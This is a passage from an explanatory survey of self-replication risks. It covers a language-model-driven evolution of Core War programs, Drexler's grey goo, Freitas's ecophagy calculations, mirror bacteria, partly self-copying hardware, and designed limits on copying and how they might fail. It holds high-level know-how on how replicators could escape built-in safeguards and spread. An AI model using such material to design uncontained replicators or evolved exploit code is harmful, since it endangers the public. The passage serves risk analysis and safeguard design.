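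The researchers gave the model a short manual for Core War's language and asked it to modify existing warriors. Their software ran the new versions in battle and kept the best for further modification. Without this process, a single warrior the model wrote from scratch beat only 1.7% of human-designed ones on average. The researchers then ran 1,000 rounds of modification and testing against each of 294 human warriors. Of the human warriors, 89% lost to at least one of the resulting programs. But each program was a specialist, and on average beat or drew with only 28% of them.

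In a second experiment, each new warrior had to fight all the previous winners. Over successive rounds, the warriors became better against human designs they had never faced, and one beat 80% of them. Across 96 separate runs, the warriors also became slightly more alike in behaviour, although their code remained as varied as before. Their behaviour changed less and less over time. Kumar and colleagues expected some of this slowing, because each new winner made up a smaller share of the opponents.

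These results partly confirm Farmer and Belin's prediction that editing would speed up evolution. Testing removed the model's bad suggestions, so it didn't need to understand the game well and only had to propose working changes much more often than chance would. The researchers did not compare the model's changes with random ones, but they cited earlier work suggesting that a language model can speed up this kind of search by orders of magnitude.

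However, the warriors could not evolve without the researchers' software. Some copied themselves during a battle, but between battles the software selected which ones to keep and prompted the model to edit them. It rewarded winning battles, and a warrior gained nothing by spreading beyond Core War.

Kumar and colleagues say that no generated program can run outside the simulated computer, because it is written in a language made only for that computer. This protection covers only the warriors, and a language model can also write code for real machines. Kumar and colleagues suggest using their method to find real security flaws before attackers do. Programs evolved for that purpose would have to run on real software or a close copy of it, so an artificial language would no longer contain them.

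## Grey goo: Drexler's warning of 1986 and the analyses of 2000 to 2004

Grey goo is the scenario in which molecule-sized replicators consume the biosphere to make more of themselves. These replicators would live on wood, leaves and flesh, unlike a digital organism, which can run only on the virtual machine its designer supplies. They would also be dangerous even if they never evolved. The American engineer Eric Drexler described them in *Engines of Creation* (1986) while promoting a new kind of manufacturing that he expected to make almost anything cheaply.

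### A machine that copies itself in 1,000 seconds

Drexler proposed a machine called an assembler, which would use a stubby arm about a hundred atoms long to move molecules into position and bond them together, following instructions on a molecular tape. Ribosomes in cells already do something similar when they build proteins by joining small molecules in the order that a strand of RNA specifies. The assembler's arm would be about fifty million times shorter than a human arm and could move about fifty million times faster, so Drexler thought a million operations a second was a modest target.

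To copy itself, a machine would need several such arms, a tape reader, chemical processors and a simple computer. Drexler put the total at under 150 million atoms, then assumed a billion to be safe. Handling a million atoms a second, the machine would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, about as fast as bacteria divide in good conditions. In ten hours one machine would become 68 billion. In less than two days the machines would outweigh the Earth, "if the bottle of chemicals hadn't run dry long before".

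Drexler feared self-replicating machines that could live on what they found outdoors. He imagined tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" that would blow about like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. At his copying speed, one machine and its copies would use up all the carbon in living things after about 105 doublings, or 29 hours, if every copy had food within reach. A machine that needs prepared chemicals is fairly safe, because it stops when they run out.

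He also saw why small replicators might be harder to restrain than large ones. A factory-sized replicator would probably depend on imported microchips, which would help keep it "on a firm leash". A molecular replicator lacks this restraint because its parts are atoms, which come ready-made.

Evolution would add little to the danger. Suppose a variant that copies itself 10% faster appears halfway through, after 53 doublings. It begins as one machine among nine million billion, and by the end its share of the population has grown less than 40-fold. The original design would consume almost everything before natural selection had much effect. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002) features swarms of evolving robots, as University of Toronto Magazine recounted, but Drexler's scenario is runaway growth. It requires a machine designed to use many kinds of raw material, survive the weather and carry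 its own description.

### Joy's essay in Wired

In April 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the idea to a much larger public with *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for Wired magazine. Joy (2000) traced his alarm to a 1998 conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The 20,000-word essay made news before the magazine went on sale. The journalist John Markoff (2000) called Joy an "unlikely prophet" from a normally optimistic industry. According to The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000), Joy's main concern was destructive self-replication.

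Joy thought self-replication made new technologies different from earlier weapons. A bomb goes off once, but if one person released something that copies itself, by accident or on purpose, the harm could be out of all proportion to the act. He therefore proposed that people give up the most dangerous lines of research. *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (Hughes, 2007) credits Joy's essay with introducing many watchdog groups to dangers that futurists had discussed for decades. One of them, the ETC Group, called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research.

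Kurzweil (2000) disagreed with Joy's remedy, arguing in *Promise and Peril* that the technologies were inevitable and calling for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. Freitas and Merkle later added that a ban would fail and would mostly delay responsible groups, who would otherwise be working on defences. Their argument depends on how well those defences would work, which Freitas had begun to study within weeks of Joy's essay.

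### Waste heat as an alarm

Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, coined "ecophagy" for the consumption of an ecosystem by replicators and calculated what would slow it down. The programmer Hal Finney disliked the title and had several other concerns, but in *Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000) he thanked Freitas for bringing numbers to a debate that too often stayed general.

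Living things would be the best food for such machines, because they supply both carbon and energy. They are about 23% carbon by weight, while the Earth's crust is about 0.03% carbon and contains little usable energy. Freitas estimated that the smallest plausible machine would have 70 million atoms and copy itself in 100 seconds. If nothing else limited its replication, it and its copies could convert the biosphere into more machines in about two hours.

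The time needed to disperse and the scarcity of some elements would slow the machines. Drifting on the wind from a single site, they would take about a month to reach the whole planet, but from 10,000 evenly spaced sites they would need only six hours. A laboratory accident would therefore leave the world some weeks to respond, while an attacker could avoid the delay by scattering the machines beforehand. Existing designs for molecular machinery contained up to 8% sulphur, and living things contain about 0.2%, so the machines might take 41 times as long to copy themselves because they would have to gather enough of it. A designer could probably avoid that by using less sulphur.

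Waste heat would be harder to avoid. Freitas took from Drexler an estimate that building a kilogram of such machinery would release about 100 megajoules, five times as much heat as burning a kilogram of wood. The Earth can get rid of extra heat only by becoming warmer and radiating more of it into space. If the machines release a total heat E, and the warmer Earth radiates an extra power P, the process takes at least

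t = E/P.

For small amounts of warming, P in Freitas's model is about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ watts per degree. Machines that take half as long therefore cause twice the warming, which makes them easier to detect. The table shows his figures for the last doubling, in which half of all the machines are built. Without the machines, the average temperature in his model is 8°C.

| Average temperature of the Earth | Last doubling at 100 MJ/kg | Last doubling at 0.1 MJ/kg |
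|---|---|---|
| 12°C | 19 months | 14 hours |
| 27°C | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 100°C | 12 days | 17 minutes |

Freitas concluded that ecophagy would take about 20 months if it warmed the Earth by about 4°C, roughly the level he thought climatologists would notice immediately. In his table, however, 20 months is the time for the last doubling alone. Once heat limits growth, each doubling takes about twice as long as the one before, so the total should be about twice the time of the last doubling, or a little over three years.

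A larger error works in the opposite direction. In the table, the last doubling releases 100 megajoules for every kilogram of living matter on Earth. But Freitas estimated that the finished machines would weigh only 23% as much as the living matter they consumed, and the last doubling produces only half of them. Correcting for both reduces the heat to about a ninth of the table's figure, and the total time at 4°C of warming to between four and five months. The corrected heat is more consistent with the available energy, because burning the whole biosphere would release only a fifth of the heat the table gives for one doubling.

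Four months is still a long warning, and satellites could detect most of the heat because it would come from the land. But the warning would be little use if no defence had yet been designed. Slower machines would give off less heat at any one time. If they took ten years, the corrected figures imply a warming of only about 0.15°C. Freitas accepted that finding such machines would require direct sampling of soil, water and air. He also estimated that they would have to remove between 0.4% and 10% of the world's biomass each year to outpace regrowth. At the upper end of that range, people would presumably notice the loss of forests before sampling found the machines.

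The alarm depends most on the machines wasting energy. Drexler thought that very careful chemistry might in theory need only 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, which would leave almost no time to react, as shown in the last column of the table. Freitas replied that nobody had a design for this, and that a machine able to digest every kind of living tissue would probably be inefficient. Plants, after billions of years of evolution, still use about 38 megajoules to fix a kilogram of carbon.

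### Machines that grow in the sea, on rock or in the air

The machines might also multiply away from living things before attacking them. On the seabed they could use methane and dissolved carbon dioxide, which together contain more than ten times as much carbon as the biosphere. Freitas calculated that a population spread over the whole seabed would warm the water detectably once it reached 20,000 tonnes, having used less than a billionth of that carbon. Solar-powered machines made from the minerals in rock would take about 2.6 years to match the mass of the biosphere, and would by then have converted the top centimetre of all land.

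Airborne machines would give much less warning. They would take carbon from carbon dioxide and power from sunlight, and could copy themselves in about 46 minutes. If each needed only air and light, one machine's descendants could block out the Sun in two days. Three and a half hours before that, the sky would be just 1% darker. Freitas suggested that very sensitive dust monitors might detect the machines at a hundred-millionth of their final number, but at the same rate of growth this would give only about 14 hours' notice.

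As a defence, Freitas proposed launching 88 kilograms of non-replicating robots from each of a million sites, roughly one per town. The robots would spread fine nets and sweep the whole atmosphere in about a day. They could catch up with the replicators, because replicators that have darkened the sky also shade one another and stop multiplying exponentially. If the replicators started from a single site, the wind would spread them slowly, which would also allow more time. Freitas may be right that all his scenarios permit early detection, but in this one detection helps only if the defensive robots are already in place.

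Freitas thought a deliberate attack would be harder to stop. An attacker's machines could multiply quietly, then stop copying themselves and begin to destroy. Defenders would have the advantage in the first phase, because disabling a complicated machine usually takes less effort than building one, but they would have to look everywhere to catch the attack that early. Freitas calculated that inspecting every non-bacterial cell on Earth once a year would take about 10²¹ microscopic robots. Joy had objected in his Wired essay that a protective shield of this kind might itself attack the biosphere.

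Freitas recommended an immediate international moratorium on building replicators that find their own food, except biological ones, which existing rules already covered. Software experiments could continue. This ban was much narrower than the one Joy wanted, because it would stop people building one kind of machine but leave them free to study the technology. Freitas also recommended constant satellite monitoring of the Earth's surface for unexplained heat, and a long-term programme of research on defences.

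### Smalley and Drexler

In September 2001 Scientific American published both sides of the continuing dispute over whether anyone could build an assembler. Drexler (2001), in *Machine-Phase Nanotechnology*, predicted that tiny robots would revolutionise manufacturing. Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued that such robots were impossible. He wrote that every nearby atom affects the outcome of a chemical reaction, so a machine would need many fingers to control them all, and fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit into the space. He argued that the fingers would also be too sticky to release the atoms they held.

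Drexler and Smalley continued the argument in Chemical & Engineering News in 2003 but did not settle it. Drexler answered that he had never proposed fingers that grip single atoms. The mechanical arm he proposed would press one reactive molecule against another, and enzymes and ribosomes already bring molecules together without fingers. Smalley replied that enzymes work in water and cannot make most of the materials that engineers use. He argued that assemblers working in water would have the same limits, and that Drexler otherwise had to explain what chemistry would replace that of living things. Drexler thought mechanical positioning could guide reactions without water.

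Smalley's reply was a strong objection to a machine that could build nearly anything, but Drexler had not claimed quite that much. Freitas and Merkle point out that he expressly denied that assemblers could build everything that could exist. A grey goo machine, by contrast, has to build only itself, but it must do so from almost any living tissue. Bacteria show that microscopic replicators are possible, but no bacterium can eat everything. That is weak evidence against an omnivorous machine, because engineers can make things that evolution cannot reach, just as, in Drexler's example, no breeder could turn a horse into a car.

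In 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that called for a study of self-replicating nanoscale machines, their release into nature and possible defences. According to Freitas and Merkle, the final law called only for a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible for manufacturing. The National Research Council published that study in 2006 and concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such manufacturing might become.

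### Factories without free-living replicators

After Prince Charles's worries about nanotechnology brought grey goo into British newspapers in 2003, the government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering for advice. They reported in July 2004 that they had found no evidence in the scientific literature that self-replicating nanoscale machines would be possible in the foreseeable future. They were more concerned about ordinary nanoparticles, which industry was already producing and people might inhale.

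That summer Drexler moved away from the design he had described in 1986. In "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" (2004), he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing did not need machines that could live on their own. Phoenix had already described an alternative in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (2003). In this factory, many tiny fabricators, all fixed in place, make small parts that other machinery joins into larger ones.

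The whole factory could make another factory, so production could still grow exponentially. But the fabricators could not move around or gather their own raw materials. The factory would depend on purified chemicals, power and instructions from outside, and its owner could stop it by unplugging it.

This design is probably also more profitable. A free-living replicator has to carry its own digestive system, computer and description of itself, which add cost without improving the product. Foresight Institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology* reports that later analysis by Drexler and others found swarms of microscopic replicators to be far from the most efficient way to manufacture things. The institute, which Drexler co-founded, also says that the grey goo scenario had kept many scientists from taking his proposal seriously, so he had a motive for abandoning the scenario. The economic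 argument doesn't depend on his motives, however. A factory owner on Earth can buy chemicals from a nearby supplier and so has less reason to want complete closure than the owner of a lunar factory, and little reason overall.

### Accident and attack

Phoenix and Drexler gave good reasons to think that nobody will release grey goo by accident while trying to make something useful. In 1986 Drexler had feared that a simple laboratory accident might release it. Freitas already doubted this in 2000. He expected that a machine able to eat the biosphere would take long, deliberate effort to design, unless it came from experiments meant to create general-purpose artificial life.

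These reasons don't apply to someone who wants to build such a machine. Phoenix and Drexler accepted that someone could build one with advanced nanotechnology, and wanted governments to prohibit it. They thought other weapons would be easier to make and more attractive to armies. That is plausible for a government that hopes to survive the war, since a weapon that consumes everything would also destroy the side that released it. It is less reassuring about a small group that wants to do as much harm as possible, and such a group would have better tools if molecular factories were widespread.

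An attacker might also choose a simpler design. Freitas thought the greatest near-term risk could come from machines that consume only one uniform, energy-rich material. His example was tyre rubber and the tar in asphalt, because vehicles would carry the machines from road to road. These machines could not destroy the biosphere, but they would need a much simpler system for breaking down material than grey goo would.

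Later surveys also treat accidents and attacks separately. At a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked participants how likely various causes were to make humans extinct by 2100. The median estimates were 5% for molecular nanotechnology weapons and 0.5% for a nanotechnology accident. The survey was small and informal, so its estimates are weak evidence of the actual risks, but the participants clearly regarded weapons as the larger danger. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) gives separate estimates for artificial intelligence and engineered pandemics, but none for nanotechnology.

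A newer warning concerns a replicator much closer to existing science. The proteins of all known organisms consist almost entirely of "left-handed" amino acids, and their DNA contains "right-handed" sugars. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against making bacteria in which all these molecules are reversed. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules, so mirror-image bacteria might infect people, animals and plants with little immune resistance. Few natural viruses or predators could attack them. The scientists thought such bacteria were at least ten years away and asked that nobody create them, even with built-in safeguards.

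Mirror bacteria, like grey goo, would be dangerous as first designed, before any evolution. They could grow on nutrients that have no handedness while natural controls failed to stop them, so they would not have to eat everything to do harm. They are also more plausible than grey goo, because ordinary bacteria already show that the design works. Smalley's objections to assemblers therefore give no reason to think that mirror bacteria are impossible.

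Scientists also responded sooner. Kate Adamala, a co-author, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped. At meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, researchers discussed how far related work should go. In January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cited mirror life as one of the reasons for the new setting of its Doomsday Clock, and noted that there was still no international plan for dealing with it. The hardest decisions concern mirror-image proteins, which could make long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror ribosome would produce them efficiently but would also be a step towards a mirror cell. Chemists can already make short mirror proteins without one, so at least some of the useful products don't require a free-living replicator, as with the molecular factory.

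## Replicating hardware and built-in limits on copying (2000–2026)

The closest attempts at a self-replicating machine all still need people to supply something. Some engineers have proposed deliberately keeping this dependence, or adding other limits that would stop a replicator from copying itself indefinitely.

### How much of themselves machines can make

RepRap is a 3D printer that prints many of its own parts in plastic. According to its website, the aim is to let an owner cheaply make another printer for someone else. *Towards a self manufacturing rapid prototyping machine*, a University of Bath study of the first version, reports that 48% of the parts in an early "child" machine were self-made, not counting fasteners. The child then printed one of its own parts, a small test of whether quality falls from one generation to the next. A change of design might raise the self-made share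 to 67%, and new tools for printing resin, conductive alloy and flexible polymer might raise it to 94%. The project later claimed 70%.

These figures count parts, so a plastic bracket counts as much as a microchip. The printer also needs ready-made plastic and a person to assemble the parts. With that help, it spread quickly. Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011) estimated in *RepRap* that there were about 4,500 machines after two and a half years. If they all descended from one machine, their number doubled about every eleven weeks.

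Xenobots, by contrast, assemble their copies but make none of the material. They are clusters of living cells from embryos of the frog *Xenopus laevis*. In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021) found that clusters moving among loose frog cells push some of them together, and that within days these form new clusters that look and move like the originals, without any genetic changes. The copying soon died out, so the team used AI to search for a parent shape that would keep it going longer. The search produced a C shape, and parents of this shape gave rise to four generations of offspring, according to the Wyss Institute's *Team builds first living robots—that can reproduce*.

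The researchers had to supply every loose cell. The offspring were balls rather than C-shaped like the parent, so they did not inherit its improved shape. Xenobots have no description of their shape to pass on, so a better shape cannot spread by natural selection. Later work has given the clusters new abilities. In 2026 *Engineered Living Systems With Self‐Organizing Neural Networks* described "neurobots", which contain nerve cells, but the researchers made these by hand from embryo tissue.

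Ellery has taken on the harder task of making a machine's working parts from materials available on the Moon. In *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (2022), he reported that his group had printed electric motors but not yet any active electronics. He had chosen vacuum tubes over microchips because a tube needs only a few materials, mainly tungsten, nickel and glass or ceramic. Because tubes are bulky and a modern computer has about 500 million logic gates, Ellery and Eiben had proposed in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* (2019) printing small analogue neural networks, each wired for one task. They had used a circuit of two artificial neurons to steer a small robot around obstacles, but the circuit was not made of printed tubes.

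The description would be bulky too. Ellery wants to store it in magnetic cores, the tiny rings used as computer memory in the 1960s, because they resist radiation. At the density of that time, about a million bits per cubic metre, a description of a billion bits would fill a ten-metre cube. In 2025 Ellery still described self-replication as a near-term capability and argued that even a nuclear reactor could be built from lunar resources. So far this is a claim about materials, and electronics are the main gap in what his group has reported making.

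In *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, Borgue and Hein (2020) asked how much of a small spacecraft could be copied despite that gap. Their probe would weigh less than 100 kg and travel between asteroids. A robotic arm would scoop up material, and a small printer would make parts from "metal clay", a metal powder held together by an organic binder. The powder would come from metallic asteroids and the binder from carbon-rich ones, so the probe might have to visit both kinds. It could copy 47 kg of its 70 kg. The other 23 kg, including chips, sensors, radios, solar cells and wiring, would come from Earth in a storage compartment.

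Printing those parts as well would take a machine of more than 100 kg, which would outweigh the whole probe and need copying itself. Borgue and Hein expect their partial replicator to be worthwhile on missions that need more than about a dozen probes. It exists only as a concept, and both asteroid mining and metal printing in near-weightlessness are immature.

Their design also limits copying without a programmed cap, because copying stops when the stored parts run out. Ten copies need 230 kg of these parts, whichever probes do the building, and a million copies would need 23,000 tonnes.

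### Six layers of protection

Ellery and Eiben proposed several layers of protection against uncontrolled replication, modelled on the way the Royal Navy defends ships against aircraft:

- build the replicators only in a central factory;
- make them depend on salt from Earth;
- make them depend on metals from a single source on the Moon;
- give them fixed control circuits that cannot learn;
- let them receive messages but not send any to one another;
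- correct errors in the description when a machine copies it.

Ellery and Eiben rejected the central factory as impractical because, without exponential growth, there is little reason to build replicators. The ban on learning is also a problem, since printed circuits vary slightly and need adjusting. They did not work out the rule on messages in detail. The scheme therefore relies mainly on the two supplies and the error correction.

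A built-in limit on copying has to withstand random copying errors, people who want to remove it, and natural selection. In Tierra, natural selection stripped out instructions that programs did not need for copying.

### Depending on supplies

Ellery and Eiben's lunar factory uses sodium and chlorine, which are scarce on the Moon, to make silicone plastics, glass and magnets, and to extract metals from rock. Both elements come from Earth as salt. The factory also needs tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium from asteroid material near the lunar south pole to make motors, tool steel and vacuum tubes. People on Earth could cut off the salt, and people or machines at the pole could cut off the metals. Because the factory recycles much of its sodium and chlorine, a salt embargo would probably prevent new factories without shutting down existing ones.

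Copying errors pose little threat to a limit like this, because changing a factory's description cannot create salt. Selection is a greater threat, because some salt is still available. A factory that wasted less salt, or recovered traces of it from the soil, could build more copies during a shortage. Each small saving would help immediately, so the limit might gradually weaken. A limit based on microchips that the factories cannot make is safer in this respect, because a partial ability to make chips would give no advantage.

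The Foresight Institute's guidelines suggest a stricter limit, making replicators depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that doesn't exist in any natural environment. A replicator could not find this substance in nature and would have to start making it. That would probably take many new steps, though a person who knew the recipe could add them all at once.

Withholding a scarce supply no longer restricts machines once they reach a place where it is common, even if they work exactly as designed. Ellery and Eiben concede that withholding salt would not work on Mars, and Ellery adds that neither embargo would work on an interstellar probe.

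Dependence on supplies is the only one of these limits that replicating hardware has demonstrated, though mostly by accident. RepRap printers and xenobots both stop multiplying when people stop supplying them. Neither has been under pressure to do without those supplies, so they provide no evidence of how long the dependence would last under selection.

### Sending the instructions from outside

Freitas and Merkle propose combining vitamins with a "broadcast architecture", in which the replicator carries no description of itself, unlike von Neumann's constructor, which has one on its tape. A central transmitter sends the instructions for building a copy, and the machine follows them as they arrive.

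This deals with random errors very well. If a machine receives an instruction incorrectly, it may build a faulty copy, but the next generation gets its instructions from the original text, not from the faulty machine. Some faults could still pass from one generation to the next independently of the text, because a worn tool may make inaccurate tools. RepRap's child machine avoided this, but only for one part in one generation.

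Selection also has little effect, because offspring cannot inherit changes to the instructions. To become independent of the broadcast, a machine would need a large memory and ways to record the broadcast and play it back for its offspring. Each of these is useless without the others, so a series of small accidental improvements is unlikely to produce them.

A builder could add all three on purpose. Encrypting the broadcast would make this harder, but the machine has to decode the instructions to follow them, so someone who owns a machine can try to read the decoded instructions. Broadcasting also means that one bad instruction, sent by mistake or by an intruder, would reach every machine at once.

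Instructions broadcast from Earth could serve factories on the Moon, where signals arrive in just over a second. They are much less practical for a probe at another star, which would wait years for an answer to any unforeseen problem. Remote control of machines is common, but no one has used it to run a population of machines that build one another from raw materials.

### Correcting errors or making them fatal

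One way to protect a replicator that carries its own description from evolving is to repair copying errors, as Ellery and Eiben propose. They suggest storing perhaps five copies of the description, as the Space Shuttle carried five computers, and adding check digits that let a machine find and restore damaged bits. They aim for an error rate of one bit in 10¹⁵. A billion-bit description would then be altered in one copy out of a million, so growing to a million machines would still produce about one altered description. Further layers of checking could make that far less likely, since the error rate falls exponentially with each added layer while the overhead grows only linearly.

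Spacecraft already use such codes, so this part of the proposal relies on tested technology. Ellery and Eiben thought their proposal might only slow evolution, not halt it. They were sceptical that anyone could fully control evolution, and warned that partial control is worse than none because it gives an illusion of control. Ellery sounded more confident in 2025, when he wrote that error correction and limits on generations can prevent the mutations that drive evolution. In support, he cited the 2019 paper and his own 2022 paper, neither of which reports a test on replicating machines.

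Selection might work against error correction. Checking takes time and memory, so a machine that skipped it could copy itself slightly faster, and its descendants would mutate more often. Something similar happens in cancer. Ellery notes that when certain DNA repair genes stop working, mutation rates rise a hundredfold or a thousandfold.

The Foresight guidelines instead make errors fatal, by calling for a replicator to encrypt its description so that any copying error will "randomize its blueprint". With a suitable cipher, changing one encrypted bit changes about half of the decoded text. The offspring would then receive nonsense instead of a slightly different design, and could not build anything. At the higher error rate used earlier, one copy in ten would contain an error and be unusable, but none would be a mutant that could reproduce.

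The cipher has to be one in which an error scrambles the machine's whole description. Many ciphers work on short blocks, so an error may scramble one passage and leave the rest readable. If that passage described a limit on copying, the machine would lose the limit but could still copy itself.

No replicating machine uses encryption in this way. The nearest evidence comes from Avida, a computer world in which programs evolve. Ellery and Eiben cite experiments there showing that a program can copy itself but be unable to evolve if every possible mutation stops it from copying. Freeman Dyson found encryption the most interesting idea in the guidelines and wondered whether cells had evolved something like it to keep viruses from taking over their genes.

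Neither approach stops a person with the right knowledge. Someone editing the blueprint can recompute check digits just as easily as a checksum. Encryption means the editor also needs the key, but every machine must carry one to read its own blueprint. A digital signature would be better, because machines can check a signature without being able to produce one, and the secret key needed to sign a new design could stay on Earth. The editor would then have to remove the part of the machine that checks signatures.

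### Counting generations

NASA's team suggested a generation counter in 1980, and Ellery's version of it imitates telomeres, the caps at the ends of chromosomes. A human cell loses 50 to 200 units of DNA from each cap when it divides, and after about 50 divisions the caps are too short for the cell to keep dividing.

In Ellery's design, a row of blank memory cells forms a tail on the machine's description. Before each round of copying, the machine physically removes one cell from its own tail, and then gives its offspring tails of the same reduced length. The parent's tail has to shrink too, because a machine, unlike a dividing cell, still exists after it has reproduced. If each machine builds r offspring per round, the population after i rounds is

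P = (1 + r)^i.

If each machine makes two offspring per round, a tail of 13 cells allows 3¹³, or about 1.6 million, machines. Ellery proposes 24 rounds for the whole Galaxy, which gives about 282 billion. His own figure is 424 billion, but it adds together the populations after every round and so counts older machines repeatedly.

Building two offspring per round requires a second counter, and Ellery considers this the weak point. If it sticks, the machine never finishes its round and goes on producing offspring without shortening its tail again. He compares the result to cancer. But the tails would still limit how many generations could follow one another. Suppose that every machine inherits the fault and builds one copy per period. The number of machines after t periods is then

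N = C(t, 0) + C(t, 1) + … + C(t, 13),

where C(t, k) is the number of ways to choose k periods out of t. A correctly working population would reach 1.6 million after 26 periods and stop. The faulty one would have about 39 million by then, and about 530 billion after 50 periods. Without any tails it would have about a million billion, so the surviving counter slows the growth enormously but doesn't keep it within a safe limit.

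Ellery adds a computer virus as a last layer of protection. If a machine starts a third offspring in one round, the virus rewrites the machine's neural networks so that they can only output their own settings. He considered cutting all the connections instead, but worried that tiny metal whiskers might grow across the gaps and restore them. The virus has to detect the third offspring without relying on the counter that has just failed. It is also idle in healthy machines, so a machine with a damaged virus reproduces as well as any other, and selection would not preserve the virus.

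Removing a physical cell is more robust than changing a stored number, but a machine still builds its offspring's tail from a description, and an error in that description could produce a longer tail. The machine also has the means to make new cells, because it builds memory for its offspring.

Ellery's counter exists only as a design, and living cells provide the only real test of such a mechanism. Selection sometimes defeats it there. Between 85% and 90% of human tumours make telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds the caps. Most of the others lengthen the caps by copying DNA from one to another, and Ellery notes that tumours can switch to this method when treatment blocks the enzyme. A million machines would give selection far fewer chances than the body's cell divisions do, so a random escape is much less likely among them.

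### Removing a limit on purpose

Freitas and Merkle call a replicator "inherently safe" if it cannot survive mutation or evolve, and does not compete with living things for resources. This definition covers accidents and selection but not a builder who leaves the safeguards out. They recommend internationally enforced legal bans to deal with such builders, along with defences like those we already have against harmful organisms. They are optimistic because humans have long lived with replicators, from yeast and farm animals to the engineered bacteria that have produced insulin since 1982. But our defences against harmful organisms often fail for a while, as they do in epidemics, and a designer could study those defences and build a machine to get past them.

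The Foresight guidelines, which are voluntary, are meant to keep the technology away from such builders. They would restrict molecular manufacturing, where possible, to people who have agreed to the rules, and would require replicating systems to leave records that others can trace. In June 2000 the nanotechnology company Zyvex became their first corporate supporter, and its president wanted funding agencies to require everyone they funded to pledge to follow the guidelines. Dyson thought the rules were perhaps a little too cautious but could easily be relaxed later.

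RepRap, by contrast, has spread because its designers share the plans with anyone who wants them. They could add a generation counter to the plans, but any owner could delete it before printing the next machine.

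## Could interstellar probes mutate and turn on each other? (2005–2025)

Sending one self-replicating probe to every star in the Galaxy would take at least 100 billion copies. Sagan and Newman feared that some of those copies would mutate and multiply without limit. Later writers thought that copying errors might instead degrade the probes or make them hunt one another. Nobody has built such a probe, so there are no data on how often one would mutate, fail or prey on another, and all the models below use assumed values.

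### The chance of one dangerous copy

Wiley thinks good engineering can make dangerous mutations very unlikely. Besides a checksum and his comparison with cell divisions in the human body, he points to ordinary computer memory, which stores each bit as a charge that leaks away. The computer must restore the charge many times a second, yet uncorrected errors are very rare.

In *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, Nicholson and Forgan (2013) reject the comparison with cells, because a probe would probably have many parts that each correspond to a cell, as well as complex software. If it had 100,000 such parts, the mission would involve as many "divisions" as a human lifetime. They still agree with Wiley that the risk of mutation would not stop every civilisation from building probes.

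The memory comparison assumes that the computer keeps working, perhaps through a flight of tens of thousands of years. Centauri Dreams' *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026) notes that we have almost no data on machines older than about 50 years, and that repair systems age too.

The risk can be calculated without any comparison to biology. Let p be the probability that making one copy produces a dangerous probe, meaning one that works, passes every check and ignores the limits on copying. If the copies are independent, the chance that N copies include at least one dangerous probe is

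1 − (1 − p)^N, or roughly 1 − e^(−pN).

For 100 billion copies, this risk is about 10% if p is 10⁻¹² and more than 99.99% if p is 10⁻¹⁰. To keep it below 1%, p must be less than about 10⁻¹³.

Whether engineers could achieve that depends on how many errors are dangerous, which nobody knows. At the error rate Ellery and Eiben aimed for, one copy in a million would have an altered description. If one alteration in a million were dangerous, p would be 10⁻¹². With von Neumann's three voting machines, only about one copy in 30 billion would be altered. Even if one alteration in a thousand were dangerous, the risk for the whole mission would then be about 0.3%, and encrypting the description could lower it further. Wiley is therefore probably right about independent random errors. But a mistake in the original design would be in every probe from the start, however accurate the copying was. Wiley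 also leaves out the possibility that someone releases a dangerous probe on purpose.

Doubling produces 100 billion probes in about 37 generations, so each line of descent collects few errors. If one copy in a million introduces an error, a probe in the 37th generation has about one chance in 27,000 of carrying any. These low odds offer little reassurance if a single error can make a probe dangerous, because that risk depends on the total number of copies.

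To cross the Galaxy in 37 generations, the probes would also have to fly about 2,700 light years at a time. In steps of six light years, the crossing takes about 17,000 generations. Longer lines of descent matter most for dangers that require several errors. Suppose two errors are harmless separately but dangerous together, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring in any copy. The chance that both ever occur in the same line is about 7 in a million with 37 generations, but up to 3 in 1,000 with 17,000.

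### Probes that cannot reproduce

One way to lower the risk is to make fewer copies that can replicate. Barlow (2012), in *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes*, described a probe made up of exploring robots and an assembler. On arrival, the robots would gather material, and the assembler would use it to make parts for a factory that builds more probes. The probes would travel at 1% of the speed of light in hops of up to 100 light years and spend 1,000 years at each stop building the factory. They would explore the Galaxy in about ten million years and 1,000 generations.

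A factory at every star would mean about 400 billion factories. But Barlow expected that after the first million or so systems, most of the rest would be of little interest. Each base could then send out about ten full probes and explore the other stars nearby with reduced probes, which have robots but no assembler. These would report back and eventually run out of fuel. He estimated that this would cut the number of full replications by a factor of about 1,000, with the following effect on the chance of at least one dangerous copy:

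| Chance that a copy is dangerous | 400 billion full copies | 400 million full copies |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹² | 33% | 0.04% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | almost 100% | 4% |
| 10⁻⁸ | almost 100% | 98% |

Leaving the assembler out of a probe is a stronger safeguard than a programmed limit, because a software error cannot supply the missing machinery. Barlow also suggested software limits on how many probes a factory could make and how many generations could follow.

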